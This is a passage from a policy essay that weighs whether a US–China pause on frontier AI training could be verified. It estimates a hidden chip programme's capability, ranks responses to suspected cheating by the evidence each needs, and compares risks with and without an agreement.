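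A government that wanted to advance quickly in AI would hardly need hidden chips, because it could expel the inspectors and start training on its declared chips. Other governments would know within days, but the breakout time might be only a few months.

### How far could a hidden programme get?

Breaking a pause is much easier than gaining a decisive advantage by doing so. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a training run of just over 10^24 FLOP would be a serious breach, but the resulting model would probably be much weaker than models that everyone could still use. A low limit therefore leaves a safety margin, which is a good answer to the objection that strict limits are impossible to verify. Inspectors who miss a small breach may still catch the programme before it has trained anything new.

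Efficiency gains shrink that margin. A cheat could also train the best existing model further, which would need much less computation than building a new one.

A government might be able to hide about 100,000 H100-equivalents from satellites, or 0.5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If three-quarters of that went on experiments, about 3 × 10^26 would remain for the final training run, less than it took to train Grok 4. Unless the secret programme had better algorithms or an existing model to start from, the model it produced in its first year would already be out of date.

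Whether it would pull ahead after that depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research, which nobody knows. Suppose a leading company normally uses ten times as many chips for research as the secret project. If progress is proportional to the number of chips, two years of secret work would achieve what the company used to achieve in about two and a half months. If progress is proportional to the square root of that number, it would achieve nearly eight months' worth.

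Suppose the others discover the programme after two years and resume their own development. If they could return to full speed immediately, they would catch up in about three months in the first case and eleven months in the second. If they had let their teams break up and needed a year to rebuild them, catching up in the second case would take nearly two and a half years from the discovery.

Staying ready to resume development is one of the best defences against a small hidden programme. Staying ready is easier for AI than it was for nuclear tests, because the chips would still be running existing models and companies would only have to keep their research staff together. However, readiness also shortens the time any side would need to gain an advantage by breaking the pause, and the other side may mistake it for preparation to cheat. Joint work on AI safety would keep researchers employed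 and arouse less suspicion, as long as inspectors could see what they were doing.

These estimates assume steady progress. If a hidden programme produced AI that could do most research by itself, a lead of a few months might become decisive before others caught up. A Chinese programme would usually first need extra time to reach the American frontier, unless it stole a model.

### From a first question to an attack

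A government that suspects cheating can respond in many ways, and it needs more evidence for some than for others. Let A be the harm a response does if the suspect is innocent, and B the benefit if the suspect is guilty. The response is worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above

A ÷ (A + B).

The ratios below are invented, but the order would probably be the same with other figures.

| Response | A compared with B | Chance of cheating needed |
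|---|---|---|
| Private questions | One-fiftieth | 2% |
| Challenge inspection | One-tenth | 9% |
| Publicity | Half | 33% |
| Sanctions | Equal | 50% |
| Resuming development | 4 times | 80% |
| Sabotage or force | 20 times | 95% |

*Asking questions* takes little effort, and an honest state may have a simple explanation, such as a cryptocurrency mine. But it also warns a guilty state that it is under suspicion, so it is best to agree on a time limit for the reply.

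A *challenge inspection* is the natural next step, and a refusal to allow one is also evidence. If a cheating state would refuse 80 per cent of the time, and an honest state protecting military secrets would refuse only 20 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise the estimated probability of cheating from 64 per cent to 88 per cent.

*Going public* puts pressure on the suspect and lets other countries check the evidence. But it may expose intelligence sources, and leaders find it hard to withdraw a public accusation.

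*Sanctions* would work best against small countries. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions, visa bans and controls on exports of chips and the equipment to make them. The United States and China could each veto joint sanctions, so either would have to punish the other on its own. Choussat and Khoja consider export controls a strong threat if a country refuses inspectors or later expels them. Export controls would hurt China more than the United States, and would take effect slowly against a programme that already had its chips.

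*Resuming development* is the most believable threat, since a state can carry it out without anyone's help. It takes away much of what the cheat hoped to gain, but it also restarts the race that the pause was meant to prevent. A government could resume in stages, for example by allowing one monitored training run as large as the one it suspects, and promise to stop again if inspectors are let in. That would punish a small breach without ending the agreement.

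*Sabotage or force* is the last resort in Scher and colleagues' proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded their institute, went further in *Time* magazine in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, according to the MIRI essay. Katzke and Futerman believe fear of such a conflict would be a sufficient deterrent, so nobody would have to attack. Choussat and Khoja mention cyberattacks on training runs, which would probably kill nobody but could still provoke retaliation.

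Force would also achieve less against data centres than it did against nuclear plants, because bombing a data centre destroys the chips but not copies of the model kept elsewhere. Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor didn't start a war, but Syria had no nuclear weapons. An attack on China or the United States could lead to nuclear war, which would be as bad as much of what the pause was meant to prevent.

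A single alarm that raised suspicion from 10 to 64 per cent would justify questions and an inspection, and perhaps sanctions if the suspect refused. A government that attacked at that point would have more than a one-in-three chance of attacking an honest state. The American government was more confident than that when it went to war in Iraq over weapons programmes that didn't exist. Such mistakes could be easier to make with AI. Rendall and colleagues note that outsiders can't count it like planes or missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win a war.

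Governments should agree on the early steps and their deadlines before a pause begins. They would then be less tempted to jump to the later steps in a crisis, and a potential cheat would have a clearer idea of L.

### A leaky agreement or none

Some cheating would go undetected, but whether that is a reason to reject a pause also depends on what would happen without one.

Take an American assessor who thinks that an open race has a 15 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, and that otherwise China has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Like Katzke and Futerman, this assessor considers the two outcomes equally bad. The chance of a bad outcome without an agreement is

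0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.32.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that China would cheat on an agreement, and a 5 per cent chance each month of detecting a secret programme. The programme would then have a 54 per cent chance of going undetected for a year. If half of such undetected programmes succeeded, the chance of a bad outcome would be 0.30 × 0.54 × 0.50, or about 8 per cent. Even with imperfect detection, the agreement is clearly better than none.

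The answer changes for somebody who thinks losing control of AI is less likely and an American victory more likely. If they put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent and the chance of China winning at 5 per cent, an open race has a 6 per cent chance of ending badly, compared with 8 per cent under the agreement, so they should reject the pause.

A Chinese assessor who gave China a 20 per cent chance of winning, and thought loss of control as likely as the first American did, would put the chance of a bad outcome in an open race at 83 per cent. China could therefore reasonably accept an agreement with a much higher risk of undetected cheating than the United States could.

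These sums leave out several drawbacks of a pause. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose sensitive information, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also estimate that if only the United States and China paused, the pause would last perhaps a couple of years before another country's developers caught up. On the other hand, anyone who thinks human extinction is much worse than losing to a rival should accept more undetected cheating than these sums would justify.

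Better detection could still persuade the confident American. If the monthly chance of finding a secret programme rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the agreement's risk would fall from 8 to about 4 per cent, below the 6 per cent risk of an open race.
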